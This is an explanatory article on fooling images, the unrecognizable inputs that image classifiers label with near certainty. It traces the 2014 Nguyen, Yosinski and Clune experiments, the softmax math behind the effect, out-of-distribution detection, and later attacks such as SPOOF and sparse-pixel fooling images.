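# Fooling images: why classifiers give confident labels to unrecognizable inputs

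## What is a fooling image?

A fooling image is an image that people cannot recognize as any known object but that an image classifier labels with near certainty. An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "lion", "library" or "motorcycle". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn to match pictures with labels from a large set of examples that people have labelled.

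A fooling image is one that people can't recognize but a classifier labels with high confidence. The term comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). The paper's leading example is a square of white noise, like television static, that a network trained on photographs labels as a lion. Noise images were the rarer kind, reaching 99% confidence or more for only 45 of the network's 1,000 labels, while regular patterns of repeated shapes reached high confidence for most of them. The paper's practical concern is that someone could hold a patch of noise up to a face-recognition camera and pass as another person without bystanders noticing anything odd.

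Whether an image counts as a fooling image depends on the viewer as well as the network. A person who knows the label can sometimes find a trace of it, such as red stitching on a white background in an image that the network labels as a baseball, so the definition assumes a viewer who has had no hint of the label. Researchers choose how confident the network must be. Nguyen and colleagues mostly report images at 99% or 99.99% confidence, while Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, counted an error whenever a network gave any label a probability above 50% on pure noise.

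### From pixels to a confidence

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is grayscale and 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers. The main network in the 2014 experiments was AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photographs from the ImageNet collection. Its input is a crop of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 154,587 numbers.

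The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. In a ReLU network, that function returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer has one unit per label, and each unit's raw total is the logit for its label. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so it is not itself a probability.

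The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. For K labels with logits z₁, z₂ and so on, the softmax value of label i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

If a network with three labels computes logits of 4 for "lion", 1 for "library" and 0 for "motorcycle", the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. People usually call the largest of these values the classifier's confidence.

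It takes surprisingly modest logits to produce near certainty. Suppose that one label has the logit z and that all K − 1 others have a logit of 0. The confidence is then p = exp(z) / [exp(z) + K − 1], and solving for z gives

z = ln(K − 1) + ln[p / (1 − p)]

| Confidence | Winning logit with 10 labels | Winning logit with 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 90% | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| 99% | 6.8 | 11.5 |
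| 99.9% | 9.1 | 13.8 |
| 99.99% | 11.4 | 16.1 |

Going from 99% to 99.9% confidence takes an increase of about 2.3 in the winning label's logit, and so does going from 99.9% to 99.99%. Moving from 10 labels to 1,000 adds about 4.7 to the logit needed at every level of confidence, because there are more competing labels. In real networks, the losing logits are not all 0, and a single close competitor considerably increases the logit needed. With 1,000 labels, one losing logit at 10 and the rest at 0, the winning logit must be about 19.3 for 99.99% confidence.

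Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits, because adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax fraction by the same factor, which cancels. For example, if a network has 1,000 labels and the losing logits are all −30, a label with a logit of about −13.9 gets 99.99% confidence. An image with weak evidence for every label can therefore still get high confidence if one label is far enough ahead of the others.

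A classifier's confidence can differ from its chance of being right. Researchers call a classifier calibrated if the two match, so that about 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are correct. A classifier can be calibrated on ordinary photographs and still give any level of confidence to static, for which every label on its list is wrong.

### No output for "none of these"

An ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these", and its softmax values always sum to one. When a picture shows something that isn't on its list of labels, the classifier still divides all the probability among labels such as lion, library and motorcycle.

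For a meaningless input, Goodfellow and colleagues would want a softmax classifier to split its probability evenly across the labels, giving each label 10% in a network with 10 labels and 0.1% in a network with 1,000. An even split is the closest a softmax output can come to "don't know". They also consider networks with a separate yes-or-no output for each label. These outputs do not have to sum to one, so all of them can stay near zero.

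A softmax classifier is a discriminative model, which means it represents p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an image x, but not p(x), the probability of the image itself. A generative model also represents p(x). One common form assigns a joint probability p(x, y) to each pair of image and label. Summing p(x, y) over the labels gives p(x), and dividing p(x, y) by p(x) gives p(y | x).

A label can be very probable given an image even when the image itself is very improbable. Suppose a generative model of handwritten digits assigns a patch of noise a joint probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ with the label "3" and a total of 10⁻⁴⁴ with the nine other labels. The probability of "3" given the image is then 99.99%, but the probability of the image is only about 10⁻⁴⁰, which may be far lower than for any real digit. A discriminative model computes the first probability but not the second.

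### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A network's training images come from a distribution, which determines what kinds of image occur and how often. A new image from the same distribution is in-distribution, and an input of a kind that does not occur in the training data is out-of-distribution. For a network trained on handwritten digits, another handwritten digit is in-distribution, while letters, photographs and static are out-of-distribution.

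Fooling images are one kind of out-of-distribution input. A clearly written letter A is out-of-distribution for a digit network, and labelling it "4" is a mistake, but it is not a fooling image because people can recognize it. An out-of-distribution input can also have a correct label among the network's options. For example, a pencil sketch of a lion is out-of-distribution for a network trained only on photographs, but "lion" is still the correct label.

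Ordinary classification is a closed-set task, meaning that every test image belongs to a known class. In open-set recognition, some images may not, so a system must classify those that do and reject the rest. The simplest method is to score each input and accept it only if the score passes a threshold. A threshold rule that aims to pick out unfamiliar inputs is called an out-of-distribution detector.

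In a doctoral thesis on digit recognition, *An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks*, Vasconcelos (1995) reported an early experiment with such a rule. He trained a small network on 1,000 handwritten digits and tested it on 2,000 other digits and 7,800 handwritten letters. The rule accepted a character only if the network's highest output exceeded all the others by a set margin. With no margin, the network accepted everything. A margin of 0.15 kept 94.7% of the digits but rejected only 17% of the letters. A margin of 0.65 rejected 64% of the letters, but also a quarter of the digits.

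Any threshold involves this trade-off, so researchers need a way to compare detectors that does not depend on one arbitrary setting. One common measure is the false positive rate at 95% true positives, where lower is better. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. The network in the thesis kept almost exactly 95% of the digits at a margin of 0.15, so its false positive rate was about 83%.

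The other common measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of familiar inputs accepted against the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. For example, if three familiar images score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60 and two unfamiliar images score 0.97 and 0.40, the familiar image scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

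Both measures depend heavily on the choice of unfamiliar inputs. Letters are a hard test for a digit network because nobody can tell a handwritten O from a zero without context. At a margin of 0.25, Vasconcelos's network accepted 288 of the 300 Os as digits. A detector's score on letters is therefore a poor guide to its score on static, and vice versa.

### Changing the image instead of the network

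Training a network uses a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how much the network's error would change if each weight changed slightly. The training program repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes this gradient, can also compute how much a chosen output would change if the weights stayed fixed and each pixel value changed slightly. The result is the gradient with respect to the input, which has one number for every pixel value in the image.

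This gradient shows how to change an image so that the network's output moves in a chosen direction. To raise the score s(x) of some label, gradient ascent replaces the image x with x + α∇ₓs(x), where ∇ₓs(x) is the gradient and α is a small step size, then repeats the step with a fresh gradient. Researchers call this activation maximization when the goal is to find an input that maximizes the activation of a particular unit or the score of a particular label. Nguyen and colleagues made some of their fooling images with gradient ascent. Their other methods mutated images at random and kept the ones that scored best, which required no gradient.

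The same tool produces a different and better-known kind of failure. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a tiny change to a correctly classified photograph can make a network change its label, for instance from "lion" to "library", although a person sees no difference. Such images are small-perturbation adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a fast recipe for them, the fast gradient sign method:

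x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

J is the network's error on the correct label, and the sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative. Each number in the image moves up or down by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the error. In their demonstration on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network of the time, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record.

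| | Fooling image | Small-perturbation adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Noise, a blank image or a random pattern | A natural image that the network labels correctly |
| Size of change | No limit | Small enough that people do not notice |
| What a person sees | No recognizable object | The original object, apparently unaltered |
| What counts as an error | High confidence in any label, since none is correct | A label other than the correct one |

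The starting image distinguishes fooling images from adversarial examples more reliably than the size of the change does. Goodfellow and colleagues made fooling images by drawing random noise and adding a single small gradient step towards a label such as "airplane". Although the step was small, the result counts as a fooling image because the noise had no correct label to begin with. They also moved a real handwritten 4 progressively further along the direction of an adversarial change. At first the network mislabeled the digit while it was still legible. With large enough steps, the image was no longer recognizable as a digit, and the network's outputs grew more extreme.

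### The rubbish class in digit recognition

Engineers who built digit readers knew long before 2014 that classifiers could give confident labels to meaningless inputs. They called these inputs rubbish and said they belonged to an imaginary extra category, the "rubbish class". Goodfellow and colleagues describe fooling images as a revival of this older idea under a new name.

The word "rubbish" already appears in the title of Bromley and Denker (1993), *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*. Vasconcelos reports that Linden and Kindermann found as early as 1989 that a multilayer perceptron, a basic type of neural network, could classify random patterns with high confidence. He also describes Smieja and Mühlenbein's "dog-paw test", a thought experiment in which a dog puts its paw on the drawing board of an unattended digit reader. The reader should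 reject the paw print, but an ordinary network isn't guaranteed to do so.

Nearly two decades before the 2014 paper, Vasconcelos went beyond random patterns and deliberately searched for rubbish, using a technique called network inversion that earlier researchers had described. He trained a network on digits from British postcodes and froze its weights. He then filled the input, a grid of 16 by 24 pixels, with random on and off values and chose a target digit. Gradient descent used the gradient with respect to the input to change the pixels until the network's outputs were close to those that would signal that digit.

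He repeated the search for all ten digits, using networks trained on machine-printed characters and networks trained on handwriting. The resulting "false digits" were badly deformed, and few people would read them as numerals. His networks had a separate output between 0 and 1 for each digit, so all ten outputs could have stayed near zero when no digit was present, but the search still found a false digit for every class.

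## How were the first fooling images made, and how well did they work?

The first fooling images made with deep networks appeared in a paper that Nguyen and colleagues posted on 5 December 2014. They write that they made the images unintentionally, while trying to produce recognizable pictures by searching for images that a classifier scored highly. They tried three methods, two using evolutionary search and one using gradient ascent.

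### The two networks

The smaller network was LeNet, a digit reader trained on the 60,000 MNIST training images. It mislabels 0.94% of the test digits. The larger was AlexNet, whose first choice among its 1,000 labels is wrong for 42.6% of ImageNet test photographs. Both came ready-trained with Caffe, a free software package, so other researchers could use the same models. Nguyen and colleagues chose AlexNet because it was well known and publicly available, although more accurate ImageNet networks existed by then.

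For AlexNet, they made images of 256 by 256 pixels. They cropped each image at the centre and the four corners, then mirrored each crop to make ten in total. An image's score was the average confidence over the ten crops, so a pattern that worked only in one exact position would have scored poorly.

### One champion per class

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, randomly alters (mutates) copies of some of them, scores each copy's fitness and keeps the best. Here the candidates were images, and an image's fitness for a label was the network's confidence in that label.

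A traditional evolutionary algorithm pursues one goal at a time, such as finding the image with the highest confidence for "lion". Nguyen and colleagues used a newer algorithm, MAP-Elites, that pursues all the labels at once. The name is short for "multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites". The archive has one slot for each label, and each slot holds the best image found so far for that label, its champion. The search runs as follows:

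1. Generate a set of random images, run the network on each, and store the highest-scoring image for each label.
2. Pick one of the stored images at random.
3. Make a copy and mutate it.
4. Run the network on the copy to get its confidence in every label.
5. Compare the copy with the champion for each label, and replace every champion that it beats.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

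Suppose the champions for "lion", "library" and "motorcycle" score 30%, 12% and 45%. The program picks the library champion and mutates it, and the network gives the copy 35% for "lion", 10% for "library" and 20% for "motorcycle". The copy scores lower for "library" than its parent, so a search for libraries alone would discard it, but MAP-Elites stores it as the new lion champion because 35% beats 30%.

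*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the general form of the algorithm. The user picks features of interest, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides them into a grid. The algorithm looks for the best solution in each cell, such as the fastest robot that is tall and light. Each new candidate competes only in the cell that matches its own features. In the fooling experiments, the 1,000 labels replace the grid cells, and one image can compete for all of them after a single evaluation.

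Moving from one goal to another, as in the lion example, is called "goal switching". It is one reason Mouret and Clune expect MAP-Elites to do better than a separate search for each cell, and they cite a 2015 experiment that found this. In the fooling paper, however, Nguyen and colleagues say that single-target evolution gave the same results and that MAP-Elites only needed less computation, but they do not show the data for that comparison. If they are right, the choice of algorithm affected how much computation was needed more than whether the networks could be fooled.

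Making fooling images for ImageNet took a lot of computation. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) re-ran the experiments with what they list as the original settings, a population of 400 images over 5,000 or 20,000 rounds, called generations. That comes to 2,000 or 8,000 evaluations per label. According to the instructions in *Fooling Code*, a public copy of the original programs on GitHub, a 5,000-generation ImageNet run takes about four days on 128 processor cores. A 200-generation run on digits takes about five minutes on an ordinary four-core machine.

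### Two encodings

An evolutionary algorithm mutates a description of the image, called the encoding. The choice of encoding affects which images the search is likely to find. Nguyen and colleagues tried two encodings.

The direct encoding is a list of pixel values. A digit image has 784 values, and an ImageNet image has 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608, because each pixel has a hue, a saturation and a brightness. Every value starts as a random number between 0 and 255, so the first images look like static. Each mutation gives every value a 10% chance of changing, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations. Each value changes independently of its neighbours, so the final images still look like static.

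The indirect encoding is a small program, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that draws the image. Stanley (2007) introduced CPPNs in *Compositional pattern producing networks* as a simplified model of how an organism grows from its genes. A CPPN takes the position (x, y) of one pixel and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it once for every position draws the whole image. It computes each pixel independently, but regular patterns still appear because the same formula applies everywhere.

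The regularity comes from the functions that nodes in these CPPNs apply to their inputs, which can be a sine, a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve), a Gaussian (a bell curve) or a linear function. If the coordinates run from −1 to 1 with zero at the centre of the image, a Gaussian node that computes exp(−x²) gives 0.78 at both x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, so the left half of the image mirrors the right. A sine node that computes sin(4πy) repeats every half unit, which gives four identical bands from top to bottom. If the output node adds the two and uses the total as brightness, the picture has four bright horizontal bands, each fading equally towards the left and right edges.

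Replacing 4π with 8π in this formula doubles the number of bands to eight, so a single mutation changes the whole image while keeping it regular. In the direct encoding, the same change would require many thousands of separate numbers to mutate in a coordinated way, which is very unlikely to happen at random.

Mutations can also change the CPPN's structure. The first CPPNs have no nodes between input and output, and the algorithm adds nodes over the generations, so the search tries simple patterns before complicated ones. New nodes tend to preserve existing regularities. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that a node that takes its input from a symmetric node can produce a symmetric pattern itself.

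Nguyen and colleagues had good reason to expect CPPNs to produce recognizable pictures. On the website Picbreeder, people had bred CPPN images by choosing the ones they liked as parents for the next generation, and had ended up with pictures they could name. When Nguyen and colleagues ran an ImageNet network on some of these pictures, its top label was often related to the name the breeder had chosen.

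### Gradient ascent

The third method starts from the average of the ImageNet training photographs plus a tiny amount of random noise. Gradient ascent then changes the pixels to raise the network's confidence in a chosen label. Nguyen and colleagues adapted this procedure from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, who used it in 2013 to visualize what a network had learned about a class. The 2013 images had some recognizable parts, such as dog faces and cup handles, but Simonyan and colleagues did not report the network's confidence in them.

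Without added constraints, gradient ascent quickly raised the confidence above 99.99%, and the images were mostly unrecognizable. Nguyen and colleagues show results for 20 classes. They stopped the search when an image reached 99.99%, so that figure isn't comparable with the medians from the evolutionary runs, which had a fixed number of generations. Adding penalties and a slight blur made the images easier to recognize but usually lowered the confidence somewhat.

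Gradient ascent requires the network's weights, but evolutionary search uses only its output scores. An outsider who can only submit images to a system and read the scores could therefore use evolutionary search in principle, although thousands of queries per label might attract attention.

### How confident were the networks?

LeNet was easy to fool with either encoding. With direct encoding, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce images of static that LeNet classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. CPPN images reached that level after a few generations. By generation 200, the median confidence was 99.99% for both encodings, and the images still did not look like digits.

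Nguyen and colleagues suspected that MNIST's small size might explain the result. A network can overfit a small dataset, learning patterns in its training images that do not hold for other images. So they repeated the experiment with AlexNet trained on ImageNet, which has more than 20 times as many training images.

| Network | Method | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Direct encoding | 200 | 99.99% |
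| LeNet (digits) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Direct encoding | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Direct encoding did much worse on AlexNet. Its median confidence was 21.59% even after 20,000 generations, and it reached 99% for only 45 classes. CPPN images had a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, and many reached 99.99%.

AlexNet's median confidence on the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which it did not train on, was 60.3%. The median was 86.7% for photographs it labelled correctly and 33.7% for those it got wrong. A typical CPPN image therefore received about the same confidence as a correctly labelled photograph, and a typical image of static received less than a mislabelled one. Even so, the 21.59% for static is more than 200 times the 0.1% each label would get from an even split over 1,000 labels.

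The limited size of the search explains much of the weak result for static, so that result is poor evidence that AlexNet resists noise. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original settings, they got similar medians, 25.89% for direct encoding and 90.81% for CPPNs. With about six times as many evaluations per label, direct encoding reached a median of 99.91% on the same network.

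The original mutation schedule may also have limited the search. If the chance of changing each number halves every 1,000 generations, it falls from 10% to about 0.0003% by generation 15,000. At that rate, a copy differs from its parent in fewer than one of its 196,608 numbers on average, and more than half of the copies are identical to their parents. The last quarter of the run may therefore have achieved very little.

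### What the patterns contain

Many of the CPPN images contained some feature of the class the network assigned them to, although it was hard to notice without knowing the label. The image for "starfish" combined the orange of a starfish with the blue of water, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Among the digits, images labelled 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those labelled 2 a horizontal bar in the lower half. The patterns for 3 and 8 often resembled each other, perhaps because a 3 joined to its mirror image makes an 8.

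Nguyen and colleagues explain this by noting that the search only has to produce features that separate one class from the others. A photograph of a starfish contains arms, a texture, a shadow and a seabed, but orange on blue may be enough to distinguish it from the other 999 classes, and the fitness score does not reward including the rest. The score does not penalize unnatural arrangements either, so the orange and blue can appear in any layout the network responds to.

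The images also varied widely between classes, with similar images appearing only for related ones. In one run, very similar images scored highly for three kinds of lizard, and another similar set did so for three kinds of toy dog. The search could instead have found one pattern and changed it imperceptibly for each of the 1,000 classes, since the 2013 work on small-perturbation adversarial examples had shown that such changes can switch a network's label.

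MAP-Elites encourages resemblance between images for related classes, because a mutated copy of the best image for one lizard class is a strong candidate for another. Separate runs produced different patterns for the same lizard and dog classes, so each class had more than one pattern that worked. The differences between runs are better evidence about the network than the resemblance within a run, which partly reflects shared ancestry.

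Many of the CPPN images consist of one motif repeated many times. The repetition could come from the encoding alone, since sine functions produce repeats whether or not they raise the network's confidence. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements by hand and ran the network again. In many images the confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had contributed to it. The researchers take this as a sign that the networks learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of an object. If a network had learned how a whole fox is put together, extra pairs of fox ears should lower its score.

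The small drop in confidence is less informative than it looks, because softmax confidence flattens out near 100%. A fall from 99.99% to 99% is less than one percentage point, but it means the winning label's lead over the other logits shrank by about 4.6, which is about as much as it grows when a label goes from 50% to 99%. Drops in the logits would have been a better measure of how much each repeat mattered.

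Some of the images Nguyen and colleagues show resemble their class once a viewer knows the label, including a chain-link fence, a computer keyboard, a bagel and a strawberry. They judged recognizability themselves and report no experiment with independent viewers. The network's median confidence of 88.11% covers all the evolved images, including any that a person might have identified, so it measures fooling only indirectly.

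The researchers entered some of the images in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming, which accepted about a third of its submissions. The jury accepted the images and gave them an award. According to the magazine Nautilus, the judges learned only weeks later that an algorithm had made the images.

### Why dogs and cats were harder

The CPPN images were less effective for ImageNet's dog and cat classes (157 to 286), which form a visible band of low confidence in the results. ImageNet has far more classes of dogs and cats than of most other things, such as cars. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations for the low confidence, and both could be true.

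The first explanation is that the network trains on so many photographs of dogs and cats that it devotes more of its units to telling them apart and may overfit them less. If this is correct, larger datasets should make networks harder to fool.

The second explanation is that labels compete, since confidence depends on the winning logit's lead over the rest. An image that looks a little like a Japanese spaniel will usually look a little like a Blenheim spaniel too, so both logits rise together. If the logit for "Japanese spaniel" is 2 higher than that of one close rival, and every other label is far behind, the confidence is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. With ten close rivals at the same distance, it falls to 1 / (1 + 10e⁻²), or about 42%, even though the evidence for the Japanese spaniel is equally strong. On this explanation, adding more classes to a dataset should make high confidence harder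 to reach.

The two explanations predict different logits. If competition is responsible, the logit for the target breed should be about as high as the logits that fooling images reach for other classes, with several other breeds close behind. If better training is responsible, the target logit itself should be lower. The paper reports confidences, which cannot distinguish the two cases. Low confidence in each breed may not protect a system that only needs to know whether a picture shows a dog. Such a system would add the confidences for all the breeds, and the total could be high even when no single breed's is.

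### Do the images fool other networks?

An image could score highly because it exploits a quirk of one particular network. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images against one network and then ran a second network on them. In the first version of the test, the two networks had the same design and training data and differed only in their random initial weights. The results appear in the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. The figures below are averages from testing each network on images evolved against the other.

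| | Two digit networks | Two ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|
| Images that got the same top label from both networks | 46.0% | 64.4% |
| Images that got the same top label with at least 99% confidence from both | 27.3% | 6.1% |
| Share of same-label images on which the original network was more confident | 92.2% | 96.6% |

Nearly two thirds of the ImageNet images got the same label from the second network. Two networks choosing independently among 1,000 labels would almost never agree, so the patterns must reflect something both networks had learned from the photographs. Confidence carried over much less well. Only 6.1% of the images received 99% confidence or more from both networks, partly because many had not reached 99% on the original network.

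The label carried over less often when the second network had a different design. AlexNet and GoogLeNet were trained on the same photographs, but GoogLeNet is more accurate, with a top-choice error rate of 31.3%. AlexNet gave the same top label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet gave the same top label to 17.3% of the images evolved for AlexNet. These rates are far above chance, but roughly four out of five images got a different top label, so an attacker who did not know which network a system used could not count on any particular image to fool it.

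In one informal test outside the laboratory, Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, pointed an object-recognition app on his phone at the wavy pattern that had scored as a starfish, and the app also labelled it a starfish. The three researchers, interviewed in *NVIDIA's Harnessing the Caffe Framework for Deep Visualization*, take this as a sign that fooling images survive changes of angle, lighting and camera. The phone's view did differ from the original file in all these ways. But this is an anecdote about a successful attempt, with no count of the patterns that failed, and the app's design and training data are not described.

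Clune told Nautilus that the networks "all kind of agree what a school bus looks like", and that what they agree on includes many things no person would call a school bus. AlexNet and GoogLeNet agreed on about a fifth of the images, which supports a weaker version of his claim.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether combining networks, which might have different weaknesses, would stop the images from working. They used an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged, made up of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet (a close variant of AlexNet). This time the search optimized images against the average confidence of all three networks. After 4,000 generations, it had found images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. The median over all classes was 65.2%, and the highest score was 100%.

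For those 231 classes, all three networks must have been fooled, because their confidence can't average 90% if any one of them gives less than 70%. The median of 65% is weaker evidence, since two networks at about 98% and a third near zero would also average 65%. AlexNet and CaffeNet are similar enough that a pattern could plausibly fool both while GoogLeNet gave it almost no confidence.

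## Do newer networks and other kinds of model fall for them?

Image classifiers designed as late as 2020 still give confident labels to meaningless images, and so do models that match pictures with captions. There is much less evidence about the chat models of 2025 and 2026, which answer questions about pictures. Researchers have tested these models with blank images, noisy images and no image at all, but no published study appears to have used images optimized to fool them.

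### The 2014 attacks on later classifiers

Gupta and colleagues repeated both evolutionary attacks on AlexNet and on two later ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Like AlexNet, ResNet-50 (2015) is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image to detect local patterns. ViT-B/16 (2020) is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and computes how the patches relate to one another.

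The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes for each attack, run both with its original budget and with 50,000 queries per class. A query is one run of the network on one image. The last row is a new attack, SPOOF.

| Attack | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, original budget | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN, extended budget | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
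| Direct encoding, original budget | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct encoding, extended budget | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

Direct encoding failed on AlexNet in 2014 largely because the search was too short. The longer search raised the attack's success rate from 65.4% of the classes to 99.1%, though it also used a larger population (1,000 images instead of 400), which may account for some of the gain. The network also mattered, since 8,000 queries produced weak results on AlexNet but a median of 95.08% on ViT-B/16.

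Newer networks were not always harder to fool. ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool with the two older attacks, with medians of about 80% even after 50,000 queries, while the more recent ViT-B/16 was by far the easiest to fool with static.

### SPOOF: one pixel at a time

The name SPOOF stands for "Simple Pixel Operations for Out-of-Distribution Fooling". The method needs no population and no encoding, and it works on each class separately:

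1. Start with a black image.
2. Pick a pixel at random, and one of its three colour values (red, green or blue).
3. Replace that value with a random number between 0 and 1, where 1 is full brightness.
4. Run the network on the new image.
5. Keep the change if the confidence in the target class has risen, and undo it otherwise.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after 50,000 queries.

Suppose the network gives the black image 0.10% confidence for "lion". The program sets the red value of one pixel to 0.7 and the confidence rises to 0.11%, so it keeps the change. It then sets the blue value of another pixel to 0.3, the confidence falls to 0.09%, and the program turns that pixel black again. This kind of search is called hill climbing. It can get stuck at a point where no single change helps, even if two changes together would.

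| SPOOF results | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median confidence | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |
| Mean confidence | 75.42% | 79.53% | 99.41% |
| Success rate | 89.12% | 96.04% | 100% |
| Share of pixels changed | 2.35% | 1.25% | 3.62% |
| Running time for all classes | 0.20 hours | 0.58 hours | 1.65 hours |

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so 1.25% is about 630 pixels and 3.62% is about 1,800. The rest of the image stays black. The earlier methods change every pixel, and the extended CPPN runs took more than 70 hours on each network.

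SPOOF was less reliable on the two convolutional networks than its medians suggest. On AlexNet, half of the classes reached 96.85% or more, but the mean was 75.42%, so the other half averaged at most about 54%. The same calculation gives at most about 61% for ResNet-50. The attack worked almost uniformly well only on ViT-B/16.

The success rate also counts many low-confidence images. With direct encoding and the original budget, ResNet-50 had a success rate of 81.34% but a median confidence of 28.67%. SPOOF was not the strongest attack on every network. On AlexNet, direct encoding with the same number of queries produced a higher median confidence and a much higher mean (93.76%), although it took nearly ten times as long.

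Gupta and colleagues describe ViT-B/16 as "arguably the current state-of-the-art classifier", but the design was five years old when their paper appeared in December 2025. They tested only three networks, and ViT-B/16 was the only transformer, which is too small a sample to tell whether its weakness is typical of transformers or comes from the way this particular model was trained.

SPOOF worked almost as well from a white starting image as from a black one, though a little more slowly, and did worst from static. ViT-B/16 was still the easiest network to fool from static, and ResNet-50 was the hardest. On LeNet, which reads digits, SPOOF reached a median confidence of 99.68% after 500 queries and changed 21% of the pixels (about 165 of 784). Retraining the ImageNet networks with fooling images as an extra class slowed SPOOF down but did not stop it.

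### How few pixels are enough?

SPOOF does not look for the smallest possible change, and its images still contain hundreds of coloured pixels. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020) had already used fewer in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?* Their "sparse fooling images" are a single flat colour with a small, fixed number of altered pixels, sometimes only one. The researchers wanted images without any trace of the class, because older fooling images often contain one, such as the stitching on a baseball.

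They found the pixels with differential evolution, which keeps a group of candidates, each a list of pixel positions and colours. To make a new candidate, the program adds half of the difference between two candidates to a third. The new candidate replaces an old one if the classifier gives it a higher confidence.

Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Altering five pixels on a black background, targeting any of the ten classes, made a network called VGG16 give that class an average confidence of 99%. Its confidence in "plane" for an all-black image had been 0%.

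The results were much less uniform for other colours and networks. Altering even 125 pixels on a blue background did not make VGG16 label the image "car". A version of ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 gave 97% for "cat" with five pixels altered on a black background, but 0% for "car" and "dog". Some failures came from the search method. A second method, which used gradients and could alter more pixels, found blue images that VGG16 labelled as cars.

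Some flat colours fooled the networks without any alteration. The same ResNet-50 labelled a plain green image "plane" with 99% confidence, and VGG16 labelled a plain red one "plane" with 97%.

The method mostly failed on ImageNet, where five pixels are 0.01% of the image. Dog and cat classes were especially hard. Kumano and colleagues attribute this to competition between similar breeds, as Nguyen and colleagues had. Gupta and colleagues write that the method produced no successful ImageNet images, but one grey image with ten altered pixels reached 91% for "centipede" on ResNet-50. That search used 1,000 candidates over 30,000 rounds, or about 30 million queries, which is 600 times as many as SPOOF was allowed for one class.

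A simple case shows why a few pixels can be enough. Take a classifier with two classes whose logits are weighted sums of the pixel values, and let δᵢ be the difference between the two weights for pixel i. On a black image every pixel value is zero, so the two logits are equal. Setting the k most favourable pixels to the maximum brightness R puts the first class ahead by

R × (sum of the k largest δᵢ)

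With two classes, 90% confidence takes a score lead of about 2.2. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, the k largest weight differences need to add up to only about 0.0086 to produce that lead. Kumano and colleagues conclude that almost all linear classifiers have sparse fooling images. But whether 0.0086 is small depends on the size of the weights, and a classifier trained on brightness values from 0 to 1 would need a sum of 2.2. Kumano and colleagues also argue that more complex models are more vulnerable, but their calculation of how fast vulnerability grows assumes that all the relevant weights are positive.

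One suspected cause in deep networks is max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so later layers detect that a feature is present but not exactly where it is. In a test on handwritten digits, a convolutional network with max pooling gave at least 99% confidence to five-pixel images for nearly every combination of digit and background. Without max pooling, the same network was fooled for all ten digits on black backgrounds but rarely on grey or white ones.

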